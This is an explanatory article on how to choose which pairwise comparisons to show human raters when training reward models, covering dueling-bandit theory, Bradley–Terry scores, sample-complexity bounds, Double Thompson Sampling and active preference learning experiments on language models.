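# Choosing which comparisons to show human overseers when feedback is scarce

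## Comparisons as data and the dueling bandit problem

A dueling bandit problem is a machine learning problem in which a learner can find out about a set of options only by showing two of them at a time to a judge and observing which one the judge prefers. The answers are noisy, each one uses up limited resources, and after each answer the learner has to choose the next pair. Researchers first studied the problem for search engines. It now also describes much of the work of overseeing AI systems, where people called raters read two outputs of a language model and pick the better one. Each such question to a rater is a comparison. There are far more possible comparisons than any group of raters could answer, so whoever runs the project has to choose which ones to ask within a budget of comparisons or rater hours.

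### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Raters can pick the better of two drafts much more easily than they can write an ideal answer for the model to imitate. Writing answers is slow and expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have a single correct response. Raters could also score each output from 1 to 5, but people use scales differently, so one rater may give a 4 to an output that another would give a 3.

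Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested scoring against comparison on seven tasks, with 100 crowdworkers per task. Some workers gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities or the age of a person in a photograph, while others saw the same items in pairs and said which number was larger. To compare the groups, the researchers converted the numerical answers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. Direct comparisons had the lower error rate on all seven tasks. The rates were 17% against 46% for city distances, but 29% against 31% for rating advertising taglines, where "error" could only mean disagreement between workers. The comparison group also finished every task sooner, presumably in part because pairing the items left about half as many answers to give.

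People do not seem to compare two items by scoring each in their heads and subtracting. One drawback of comparisons is that each carries one bit of information, while a score out of 100 can carry several. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing is better when its noise is low enough, and they advise running a small pilot on items with known answers to check whether it is.

Experts show a similar pattern. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings using both comparisons and ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between experts was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The comparisons ranked the paintings but gave no absolute scale, so they could not show whether any of the paintings were good. Comparisons may have no advantage over ratings when a language model judges in a person's place. *Pairwise or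 Pointwise?* (2025) reports that comparing can then magnify unimportant differences in tone or style.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers mostly use comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives each output a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

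P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of outputs A and B. If the scores are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's score is higher by 0.4, A's chance is about 60%, and if it is higher by 2, A's chance is about 88%.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model, replace its final layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network to maximize the predicted probability of the raters' actual choices. As Liu and colleagues explain, the data determine only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score, for example, leaves each predicted probability unchanged. Developers then train the original language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, because it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

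All this takes a lot of comparisons. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) calculates the time needed for 100,000 of them, roughly the scale of one well-known project on summarizing text. At five minutes each, they would take one person about 8,300 hours, or four years of 40-hour weeks without a holiday.

The number of possible pairs grows faster than a developer can add staff to judge them. K options make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 50 paintings make 1,225 and 1,000 outputs make 499,500. Zhao and colleagues found even 1,225 too costly and had their experts judge 612 in each category of painting. In a proxy study, the ranking from half the pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from all of them, which suggests that a developer can skip many comparisons, though it is difficult to know which ones.

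### The dueling bandit problem

The name "dueling bandits" dates from 2009. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and in the ordinary bandit problem a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about each by playing it. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, studied a case where the payout can't be observed. A search engine cannot measure how satisfied a user is with a page of results, and raw clicks mislead because people click on whatever is near the top. But the engine can merge the results of two ranking methods into one list and record which method's results get more clicks, so that each search becomes a comparison. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, studied the version with a fixed list of options. Their example is a company that installs a search engine for a new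 customer and has to find out which of the engine's built-in ranking methods suits that customer's documents.

In an AI project the options might be answers, policies or whole models. The preference matrix is the table of probabilities that each option beats each other option. Here is an invented one for four models, where each cell gives the chance that the model in the row beats the model in the column:

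| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 | – | 0.60 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – |

The two entries for any pair add up to 1. The learner has no access to the table and receives only individual wins and losses. In the standard set-up, the outcomes are independent and the probabilities stay fixed over time.

A pair's gap is the distance between its win probability and one half. The gap is 0.4 for B and D and 0.01 for A and B. A pair with a small gap is a near-tie. Model A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other with probability above one half. A Condorcet winner may not exist, because preferences can be circular, and there are competing definitions of "best" for that case. But most work on dueling bandits assumes there is one, as Saad, Thuot and Verzelen note in *The Sampling Complexity of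 Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026).

No set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces this table. If A is slightly ahead of B, and B beats C 75% of the time, the formula puts A's chance against C at about 76%, but the table has 60%. A reward model with one score per option would get some of these pairs wrong, however many comparisons it was trained on.

### Three goals

What counts as a good comparison depends on what the developer wants at the end.

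One possible goal is low regret, which means losing as little as possible while learning. Yue and colleagues define the regret of a comparison as the sum of the gaps between the best option and each of the two options shown. In the table, showing B and D gives a regret of 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. Showing A against itself gives no regret but also no information. This is the right measure when real users have to use what the learner shows them, as they do in a search engine.

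Another goal is to name the best option once the comparisons are over, no matter how bad the options shown along the way were. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), distinguish regret, which depends on which options the learner shows, from sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to reach an answer at a stated confidence, which counts every comparison equally. Sample complexity is a better fit for paid raters who work through outputs before release, because a bad answer takes as much of their time as a good one.

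Keeping regret low can conflict with making a good final pick. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a drug trial, in which the test subjects are themselves patients, with a test of face creams, in which only the product that reaches the shops matters. They proved, for ordinary bandits, that a tighter guarantee on regret forces a weaker guarantee on the final pick. A learner with low regret soon almost stops trying the options that look poor, so it rarely discovers that it has misjudged one. In the long run, the expected shortfall of the final pick shrinks exponentially with the number of trials under even sampling, but only as a power of that number with the best possible regret. With small or moderate numbers of trials, Bubeck and colleagues found that low-regret methods can still make the better final pick.

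A developer may instead want an accurate reward model, which takes more than finding the winner. Someone looking for the best of the four models can drop D after a few losses. A reward model also has to score D correctly relative to C, and score outputs no rater has seen, because training will push the language model towards high-scoring outputs, including those scored highly by mistake. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* makes a similar distinction between measuring preferences accurately and making good decisions now.

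### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

A developer can decide when to stop collecting comparisons in two ways. Under fixed confidence, the developer sets an acceptable chance of error, say 5%, and the learner keeps requesting comparisons until it can certify an answer at that level. Under fixed budget, the developer sets the number of comparisons, and the learner gives its best answer when they run out. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) explains that with only two options, this is the choice between a statistical test with a stopping rule and one with a set sample size.

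Human oversight usually resembles the fixed-budget setting, since a set number of raters are hired for a set number of weeks. Much of the theory concerns fixed confidence. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects the two for ordinary bandits. Its method splits the budget into equal shares and runs a fixed-confidence algorithm on each, with a very strict error target at first and looser ones later. It accepts the answer of the first run to finish within its share. This requires no more comparisons than fixed confidence does, up to logarithmic factors. Those factors can still multiply the cost of a real project several times over, and a fixed-budget answer doesn't come with a certificate of its reliability.

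### What one pair costs

Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability ½ + gap, and a developer asks n times and goes with the majority. The majority is wrong only if A's share of the wins falls short of its expected value by at least the gap. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, puts the chance of that at no more than e^(−2n × gap²). Set this equal to the acceptable error d and solve for n:

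n = ln(1/d) / (2 × gap²)

For d = 0.05 and five minutes a comparison, the approximate figures are:

| Gap | Comparisons | Rater time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 50 minutes |
| 0.2 | 38 | 3 hours |
| 0.1 | 150 | 12.5 hours |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 1,250 hours |

Reducing the chance of error from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more comparisons, but detecting a gap ten times smaller between two options takes a hundred times as many. In the invented table, A beats B only 51% of the time, so one full-time rater would need 31 weeks to determine which is better.

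The formula somewhat overestimates the number of comparisons needed. A normal approximation gives about 65 for a gap of 0.1 and 6,800 for a gap of 0.01. But even the best method still depends on the square of the gap. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, proved that any method that is reliable on every problem needs on the order of ln(1/d)/gap² comparisons, times a small extra factor when it does not know the gap in advance.

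In practice, nobody knows the gap in advance. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, choose the smallest gap that matters and use it to cap the number of comparisons per pair, at close to the value given by the formula above. They stop early if one option is clearly ahead, so easy pairs need far fewer comparisons than the cap allows.

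Regret grows more slowly than the number of comparisons as the gap between two options shrinks. Telling the best option from a rival takes about 150 comparisons at a gap of 0.1, for a total regret of about 150 × 0.1 = 15. At a gap of 0.01 it takes about 15,000 comparisons, for a total regret of about 15,000 × 0.01 = 150. The near-tie takes a hundred times as many comparisons but adds only ten times as much regret, so a search engine can tolerate near-ties that would be too expensive to settle with paid raters.

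The calculation depends on raters being right on average. When most of them make the same mistake on a question, repeating it only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Gleave and Irving distinguish two reasons a learner can be uncertain how a comparison will come out. One is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data would remove. For example, a reward model trained only on summaries of news stories may be unable to predict which of two summaries of a legal contract people will prefer, even if nearly all of them would prefer the same one. A few comparisons of contract summaries would fix that.

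Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the answers themselves. If two summaries are equally good and raters split evenly between them, a thousand more answers will give a very precise estimate of the split but won't make the next rater's choice any more predictable. Whether a comparison is worth collecting depends a great deal on whether the uncertainty comes from this randomness or from too little data, and we can't tell which from a reward model's prediction of 50% alone.

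### Five answers

Researchers have proposed five main ways to choose the comparisons:

- Search for the winner: spend the budget on options that could still turn out to be the best.
- Ask about near-ties and uncertain pairs, where the current model is least sure of the answer.
- Show clear contrasts, so that raters can see the difference and answer reliably.
- Choose at random and put the effort elsewhere.
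- Match comparisons to judges, so that each question goes to the person or AI judge best placed to answer it.

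## The case for searching for the winner

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model and will release one of them. Once raters have established that a version loses to another, the developer can rule it out without learning whether it would have come eighth or ninth. Any comparison that cannot change which version is released is wasted. If raters split 50.5% to 49.5% between the two worst versions, putting those two in order with a 5% chance of error takes about 60,000 comparisons, and the developer can skip all of them.

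The argument assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. Under that assumption, researchers have worked out fairly precisely how many comparisons it takes to find it, and the number can be far lower than the obvious method requires.

### Comparing the winner with every rival

The obvious way to prove that an option is the Condorcet winner is to show that it beats each of the others. Settling one pair takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/gap², so settling all of the winner's pairs takes a number proportional to

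ln(1/d) × (the sum of 1/gap² over the winner's rivals)

where d is the acceptable chance of error. At the start, of course, the developer doesn't know which option's pairs to settle. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games*, gave an algorithm that finds the winner at a cost of this order anyway. It relies on the fact that only the winner's row of the preference matrix has every entry above one half.

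Here is an invented preference matrix for four new models:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.10 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.10 | – | 0.60 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – |

A is the Condorcet winner, but it only just beats C and D. Its gap is 0.4 against B and 0.01 against each of the other two, so the sum of the inverse squared gaps is 6.25 + 10,000 + 10,000, or about 20,006. To keep the total chance of error within 5%, a developer could allow each of the three pairs a third of that. The formula for a single pair then gives about 41,000 comparisons in all. At five minutes per comparison, this would take one full-time rater 85 weeks, nearly all of it spent on A's two near-ties.

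### Ruling out the losers

A Condorcet winner beats every other option, so losing to any one opponent rules an option out. *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems* (Karnin, 2016) uses this kind of shortcut to find winners with fewer comparisons. In the example, raters can compare C with B, which beats it 90% of the time, and rule C out without comparing it with A.

| Loser | Gap to A | 1/gap² | Strongest opponent | Gap to that opponent | 1/gap² |
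|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.4 | 6.25 | A | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| C | 0.01 | 10,000 | B | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| D | 0.01 | 10,000 | B | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| Sum | | 20,006 | | | 19 |

With the same allowance for error as before, eliminating each loser now takes about 13 comparisons, for a total of 39, or a little over three hours of rater time. Only A is then left, although no rater has compared it with C or D. Choosing A therefore depends on the assumption that there is a Condorcet winner. If raters would prefer C to A 51% of the time, the same 39 comparisons would still leave only A.

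A developer who needs raters is unlikely to know in advance which opponent would beat each losing option, so Karnin's method works in rounds. An exploration step with a loose error target proposes a likely winner and a strong opponent for each of the other options. A verification step then checks the proposal against the strict target. If the check fails, the method returns to exploration. Only verification has to meet the strict target, so when the acceptable error is very small, finding the winner takes about as many comparisons as verifying it.

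Exploration takes many comparisons when there are many options. As Saad and colleagues point out, Karnin's bound includes a term that grows with the square of the number of options, however loose the error target. For 1,000 options, that term is in the millions. Karnin's guarantee also covers only the average number of comparisons. In the NIPS reviews of *Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems* (2016), one referee objected that earlier methods had a stronger guarantee, which held with high probability. The referee also asked for experiments, since the paper had none.

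### Search and certification

Saad and colleagues worked out how many comparisons it takes to find the strong opponents as well as to use them. For a losing option among K, let g be the gap in its s-th heaviest loss, so that s opponents beat it by at least g.

An opponent picked at random is one of those s with probability s/K, so it takes about K/s picks to find one. Recognizing a loss of that size takes about 1/g² comparisons per pick, so the search takes about K/(s × g²) comparisons. The learner then has to certify the loss, which means confirming it at the strict error target. This takes about ln(1/d)/g² more comparisons.

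The learner can choose how good an opponent to hold out for. Suppose there are 100 options, and one of them loses heavily to a single opponent (a gap of 0.4) and moderately to 49 others (a gap of 0.1). Ignoring constants, the costs of ruling it out are:

| Opponent the learner settles for | Search | Certification, d = 5% | Total | Certification, d = one in a million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
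| Only the strongest | 625 | 19 | 644 | 86 | 711 |
| Any of the 50 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,382 | 1,582 |

If a 5% chance of error is acceptable, using the first adequate opponent takes fewer comparisons than searching for the strongest one. Certification at a one-in-a-million chance of error takes so many more comparisons that even a long search for the strongest opponent reduces the total.

Adding up these comparison counts over all the losing options gives nearly the total number of comparisons needed. The remainder is ln(1/d) times the largest count for any single search. Long and short searches tend to average out over many options, but a guarantee that holds with high probability has to allow for one unusually long search.

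The algorithm of Saad and colleagues does not need to know the best trade-off in advance. It works roughly as follows:

1. Set a tentative budget and share it equally among the options still in contention.
2. For each of these options, spend a quarter of its share looking for the opponent that beats it most heavily, and another quarter measuring that loss. The opponent can be any of the original options, including those already out of contention.
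3. Spend the other half measuring how the option does in its harder match-ups with the options still in contention. The target is a result between the bottom eighth and the bottom quarter.
4. Add the two measurements to get a score, counting the heaviest loss as zero if it turned out to be a win. Drop the eighth of the options with the lowest scores, and repeat until one is left.
5. Stop if the evidence passes a strict test. Either the options dropped in every round all had clearly negative scores, or direct comparisons show that the survivor beats everyone. If neither holds, double the tentative budget and start again.

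It is important to keep the dropped options as opponents. In the four-model example, B can't win, but comparisons with B provide the best evidence against C and D. A knockout tournament that eliminated B after its loss to A would then have to settle A's near-ties. The measurement in step 3 protects a winner that has a near-tie, because the winner's hardest match-up alone would look much like a narrow loss.

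Saad and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − d, the algorithm needs no more comparisons than the smaller of two numbers, up to logarithmic factors. The first is the number needed for the winner's own comparisons, and the second is the number needed for search and certification combined. For the four models at d = 5%, these are about 60,000 and 206.

Neither number is an estimate for a real project, because the logarithmic factors include one raised to the sixth power and the stopping rule contains a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. With four options, the algorithm doesn't begin a run until its tentative budget passes about 330 comparisons. A developer with so few models would do better with a simpler method, and the theory is more useful for hundreds of options.

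### Why the cost can't go much lower

The matching lower bound also has a part for each use of comparisons. For certification, any method that is reliable on every problem needs on the order of ln(1/d)/gap² comparisons per loser, where gap is the loser's gap to its strongest opponent. With fewer, there would not be enough data to distinguish that loser from a true winner.

To show that the search is unavoidable, Saad and colleagues take a preference matrix and shuffle which opponents each option loses to, keeping the sizes of the losses the same. A learner that doesn't know which opponents cause the heavy losses has to search for them, and for at least one shuffle, any reliable method needs nearly the full number of search comparisons with probability at least d. Together, the two parts of the lower bound match the algorithm's guarantee up to logarithmic factors. But the lower bound for search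 applies to the hardest shuffle, so a developer with good prior knowledge of which opponents are strong could still do better.

The analysis also supports the referee's concern about averages. When the acceptable error is very small, the number of comparisons a method can guarantee with high probability may be as much as K times its average. A developer with a fixed number of rater hours cares about the guaranteed number, because a method with a good average can still run out of comparisons before it finishes.

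These savings come from preferences that a single score per option describes badly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the option with the highest score is every loser's strongest opponent, so the two sums in the four-model example would be equal and comparing losers with other opponents would save nothing. The example is far from fitting that model. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to A's results against B and B's against C would give A a 99% chance of beating C, when the actual chance is 51%.

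Saad and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial preference matrices. With 64 options, it needed fewer comparisons than the method of Maiti and colleagues, while Karnin's method was sometimes competitive. With 100 to 900 options, the number of comparisons Karnin's method needed rose much faster. Saad and colleagues scaled each method by a fixed factor to make up for overcautious constants, so the growth rates are more informative than the exact counts.

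There is some evidence from human preferences too. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, studied comparisons that differ in cost, as when one model is much more expensive to run than another. In their lower bound, the best opponent for ruling out a loser is the one that gives the most evidence per unit of cost. In the four-model example, comparing D with C would be better than comparing it with B only if the comparison with B cost more than about 18 times as much.

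Gharat and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the outputs of two models. The data covered text, image generation, vision and search, and they report that a Condorcet winner existed in practice. Their algorithm found it at lower cost than both an algorithm that ignored costs and a version of Karnin's method adapted to unequal costs. However, they set the acceptable chance of error at one in ten billion, which is much stricter than most developers would need and favours methods designed for very high confidence.

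### Finding the winner while keeping regret low

Showing two options at a time eases the conflict between keeping regret low and choosing the winner reliably, because the learner can put the current leader in one position and test challengers in the other.

Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, used this to build one search procedure for both purposes. The learner starts with any option as champion. The champion plays one other option, then the winner of a knockout tournament between two more, then the winner of a tournament among four more, and so on until every option has taken part. Only the true winner's matches have to be decided correctly, so cycles among the losers don't affect the result.

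For a given smallest gap, the number of comparisons needed to find the winner grows only in proportion to the number of options. After the search, a learner designed for low regret continues to test the other options against the search's champion. If a round adds no regret whenever the winner is one of the two options shown, total regret stays finite however long the process runs.

The bound's weakness is that it depends on the smallest gap between any two options. For the four models, it is proportional to 4/0.01², or 40,000, so it loses the advantage of ruling out C and D by comparing them with B.

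### Double Thompson Sampling

The low-regret method with the most influence on language model research is older. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, adapted an idea from 1933. In Thompson sampling, the learner draws a random guess from everything the data leave plausible and acts as if the guess were true. While there is little data, the guesses vary widely and the learner tries many options. Later the guesses settle down, and it mostly shows the best one. Wu and Liu use separate draws to choose the two options in each comparison:

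1. For each pair, take the observed win rate and add a margin of error, which gives the most favourable rate that the data allow. Count how many rivals each option would beat at its most favourable rates, and keep only the options with the highest count.
2. For each pair, draw a plausible win probability from a beta distribution with parameters wins + 1 and losses + 1. After 3 wins and 1 loss, most draws fall between 0.28 and 0.95. After 300 wins and 100 losses, nearly all fall between 0.7 and 0.8.
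3. Choose as the first option the one that beats the most rivals in this random table, out of those kept in step 1.
4. Draw a new probability for each rival against the first option. Leave out any rival that the data already show to be better than the first option, since there is little left to learn from that pair. Choose the rival with the highest draw. If no draw is above one half, show the first option against itself.
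5. Record the answer and repeat.

Step 1 prevents the learner from getting stuck. Wu and Liu imagine a Condorcet winner that beats every rival just 50.1% of the time, and a second option that loses to the winner but always beats everyone else. With ten options, the second option beats at least eight rivals in nearly every random table. The winner's results are close to coin flips, so it typically beats four or five. Without step 1, the learner could keep choosing the second option for a very long time. Step 1 drops that option as soon as the data show that it loses to the winner.

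For problems with a Condorcet winner among K options, Wu and Liu proved that their algorithm's regret after T comparisons grows no faster than K ln T + K² ln ln T, up to constants. The first term dominates when K is fixed and T is large. In simulations with five search-engine ranking methods, the algorithm had much lower regret than nine earlier ones. One of the nine was already known to be optimal in the long run, so the advantage came from learning faster early on. The algorithm also coped well with answers that arrived late and in batches, which is how raters usually deliver them.

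In the four-model example, though, Double Thompson Sampling would be an expensive way to pick a winner. Once A is the favourite, step 4 keeps bringing back C and D as challengers, because it takes so many comparisons to show that A beats them. In a run of a million comparisons, Wu and Liu's bound allows roughly 69,000 between A and each of these challengers. That adds little regret, but a developer paying raters would be buying tens of thousands of comparisons to rule out C and D as the winner, when comparisons with B had already ruled them out.

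### The 2024 experiments on language models

In a language model project, the options are freshly written responses, so the learner can't keep a table of wins for every pair. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) replaced the table with ten small reward models trained on the same feedback. The ten agree where the data are sufficient to determine which response is better, so disagreement among them indicates epistemic uncertainty.

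For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses. The learner picked one of the ten reward models at random and took the response it scored highest, then repeated the draw until it had a different response for the other side of the comparison. Both responses therefore had some chance of being the best. After every 32 answers from the raters, the learner updated its reward models. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro, which predicted about 75% of real human choices correctly, simulated the raters.

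At the end, the researchers used the learned reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and measured how often the simulated rater preferred that response to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson Sampling matched the result of 30,000 random pairs with about a tenth as many comparisons. It also did better than choosing responses by predicted score alone.

For one prompt, the simulated rater preferred the better of two responses 57.5% of the time. Both methods at some point ranked the worse one higher, but only the one that tracked its uncertainty corrected the mistake. A third method, which chose the pair whose outcome was most uncertain, learned quickly at first but then fell well behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that it used comparisons to refine the scores of responses already known to be poor.

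The experiment's conditions were almost ideal for searching for the winner. The language model never changed, and the only task was to pick the best of its responses. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model, so every prompt had a best response and no preferences were circular.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, trained the language model itself as the answers came in. They argued that Double Thompson Sampling suits serving users but not querying paid raters. In both cases, their learner chose the first response by Thompson sampling. It chose the second the same way for users, but for paid raters it chose the response whose result against the first was most uncertain.

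They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model in place of human raters. The version for paid raters reached the same quality as random pairs with a fifth to a half as many comparisons. The version for users showed better responses during training but produced a weaker final model, partly because pairs of similarly good responses made poor training data. Choosing both responses purely for uncertainty gave the worst responses during training and a final model whose quality fell between the other two.

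These experiments are now dated. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 simulated answers to match the results of standard training on 200,000. The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold saving at a million answers is an extrapolation. Part of the gain came from updating the language model continuously rather than from the choice of pairs.

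The follow-up also dropped Double Thompson Sampling. The learner took 16 responses and chose the pair for which its reward models' predictions differed most, essentially the rule that had performed worse in 2024. One plausible reason it worked better this time is that the language model was improving throughout, so fewer comparisons involved responses already known to be poor.

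## The case for asking about near-ties and uncertain pairs

The 2026 Google DeepMind experiment used the pair on which its reward models disagreed most. That rule suits a developer who cares more about an accurate reward model than about finding one best response. A reward model learns little from answers it can already predict, so the developer should ask raters about pairs where its predictions are uncertain. But predictions can be uncertain in more than one way, and each leads to different comparisons.

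### Optimal design

Long before language models existed, statisticians studied how to choose measurements that make estimates as precise as possible, a field called optimal design. To apply it to comparisons, suppose that each output has d measurable features, such as accuracy and politeness, and that its score is a weighted sum of them. The developer wants to learn the weights. When raters compare outputs A and B, only the differences between the two outputs' features matter. Let z be the list of those differences. Their weighted sum is the difference between the two scores, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a win probability p.

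Under this assumption, answers about one pair also help to predict answers about others. If raters keep choosing polite answers over rude ones on cooking questions, the model will expect them to do the same on tax questions. The information matrix keeps track of how much the answers have revealed about the weights:

H = the sum of p(1 − p) × z zᵀ over all the comparisons made

D-optimal design picks comparisons that maximize the determinant of H, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights. G-optimal design picks comparisons that minimize the largest variance in estimated score difference across all pairs. For each pair, this variance is roughly zᵀH⁻¹z.

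Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons to divide between two pairs. The outputs in one pair differ by one unit of accuracy, those in the other differ by one unit of politeness, and raters split almost evenly on both, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25. Using 90 comparisons on accuracy and 10 on politeness gives a determinant of 22.5 × 2.5, or about 56, and a largest variance of 1/2.5 = 0.4. Using 50 on each gives a determinant of about 156 and a largest variance of 0.08, so the even split is better on both criteria. The determinant would be zero with no comparisons on politeness, because answers about accuracy give no information about the weight on politeness.

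The factor p(1 − p) is the mathematical reason for preferring close pairs. It is 0.25 when raters split evenly, 0.09 when they split 90–10 and only 0.01 when they split 99–1. Raters choose the better of two outputs 98% of the time if the scores differ by 4, and 99.8% of the time if they differ by 6. Telling these two cases apart takes hundreds of answers. Score differences of 0 and 2 give 50% and 88%, which a couple of dozen answers will usually distinguish.

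An answer about a near-tie gives a lot of information about the size of the score difference, even though learning which output raters prefer takes many answers.

### Width and position

D-optimal and G-optimal design both try to make the estimates precise, whatever the estimates turn out to be. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this is the wrong aim if the reward model's job is to put two outputs in the right order. For that, what matters is whether the confidence interval for the score difference contains zero. Here is an invented example with two pairs:

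| | Estimated score difference | Margin of error | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Pair 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

A G-optimal rule would choose pair 1 next, because its interval is three times as wide as pair 2's. But pair 1's whole interval lies above zero, so the developer already knows which output raters prefer. In pair 2, raters could still prefer either output.

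Zhao and Jun turn this into a greedy rule. For each pair, the learner subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error, which gives −0.5 for pair 1 and 0.3 for pair 2. It shows the overseer the pair with the highest result, updates its estimates and repeats. Optimal design chooses comparisons to reduce the margin of error. Uncertainty sampling, a much older rule, uses the size of the estimated difference and always picks the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%.

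They also define the best way to divide a whole budget. It is the division that minimizes the largest value, over all pairs, of

√(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |score difference|

The numerator is the pair's standard error, which is the only part G-optimal design uses. Because the fraction divides by the score difference, a near-tie needs a much smaller standard error than a clear pair to reach the same value.

The benefit depends on how many clear pairs there are. Zhao and Jun consider d pairs with no features in common, so answers about one pair don't help with the others. One pair has a small score difference, ε, and the rest have a difference of 1. A G-optimal rule spreads the comparisons almost evenly, so each pair gets roughly as many as the near-tie needs, and the total grows like d/ε². The greedy rule stops asking about a clear pair once that pair's interval no longer contains zero, so the total grows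 like d + 1/ε².

With ε = 0.1, raters prefer the better output in the near-tie 52.5% of the time. If a pair counts as settled when its score difference is twice its standard error, the near-tie needs about 1,600 comparisons and each clear pair about 20. The totals are:

| Number of pairs | Spread evenly | Stopping when each pair is settled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 16,000 | 1,800 |
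| 100 | 160,000 | 3,600 |

When pairs have features in common, the best way to settle a near-tie may be to ask about a different pair. Suppose the weight on politeness is 0.5, and two answers differ only by a tenth of a unit of politeness. Their scores then differ by 0.05, and settling the near-tie directly would take about 6,400 comparisons. But raters prefer the more polite answer only if the weight on politeness is positive, and the developer can establish that with about 68 comparisons of two answers a full unit apart. Zhao and Jun's formula allows for this, since the pairs it selects need not be the ones with the large fractions. The shortcut assumes that scores are a weighted sum of features. If raters like a large increase in politeness but find a small one irritating, the 68 comparisons will give the wrong answer for the near-tie.

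### What Zhao and Jun proved and tested

Zhao and Jun also give an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, it uses the current estimates to work out how best to divide the comparisons among pairs, collects the answers, and drops the pairs whose estimated difference is safely away from zero. The final model puts every pair in the right order with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of error. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term in the number of comparisons is the square of the smallest achievable value of the formula above.

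This main term is close to the best possible when no pair is very lopsided. Zhao and Jun compare it with the corresponding quantity in a lower bound for any method that is reliable on every problem. The main term is at most 1.4 times that quantity if no pair is more lopsided than 90–10, but it could be about 13 times as large if some pairs are as lopsided as 99–1.

The other terms make the guarantee useless for planning a real project. The algorithm starts with a warm-up whose length comes from a formula with large constants. For 100 pairs with 15 features, score differences of up to 1 and a 5% chance of error, the warm-up alone takes more than six million comparisons. At the end, the algorithm collects new answers for all the comparisons from the main rounds, because its confidence intervals are valid only for pairs chosen without looking at the answers.

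Zhao and Jun tested a practical version of the method, with a warm-up of 75 comparisons, in a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features. Simulated raters preferred the better output 65% to 73% of the time in 60 easy pairs, but only 51% to 52% in 40 hard ones. After about 10,000 comparisons, and also after 20,000, the method had settled more pairs than random choice and four other active methods. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it used its comparisons on the hard pairs, which all differed in the same direction, and so learned little about the other features.

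Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on a public Anthropic dataset of human judgements comparing chatbot answers. They trained only a final scoring layer on top of a small, fixed language model and requested 50 judgements at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices better than all five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but ended close to the greedy rule, although it has failed in other tests on language models.

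They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and judged the picks with two larger reward models. The greedy rule beat every alternative on average at all three budgets, but its advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

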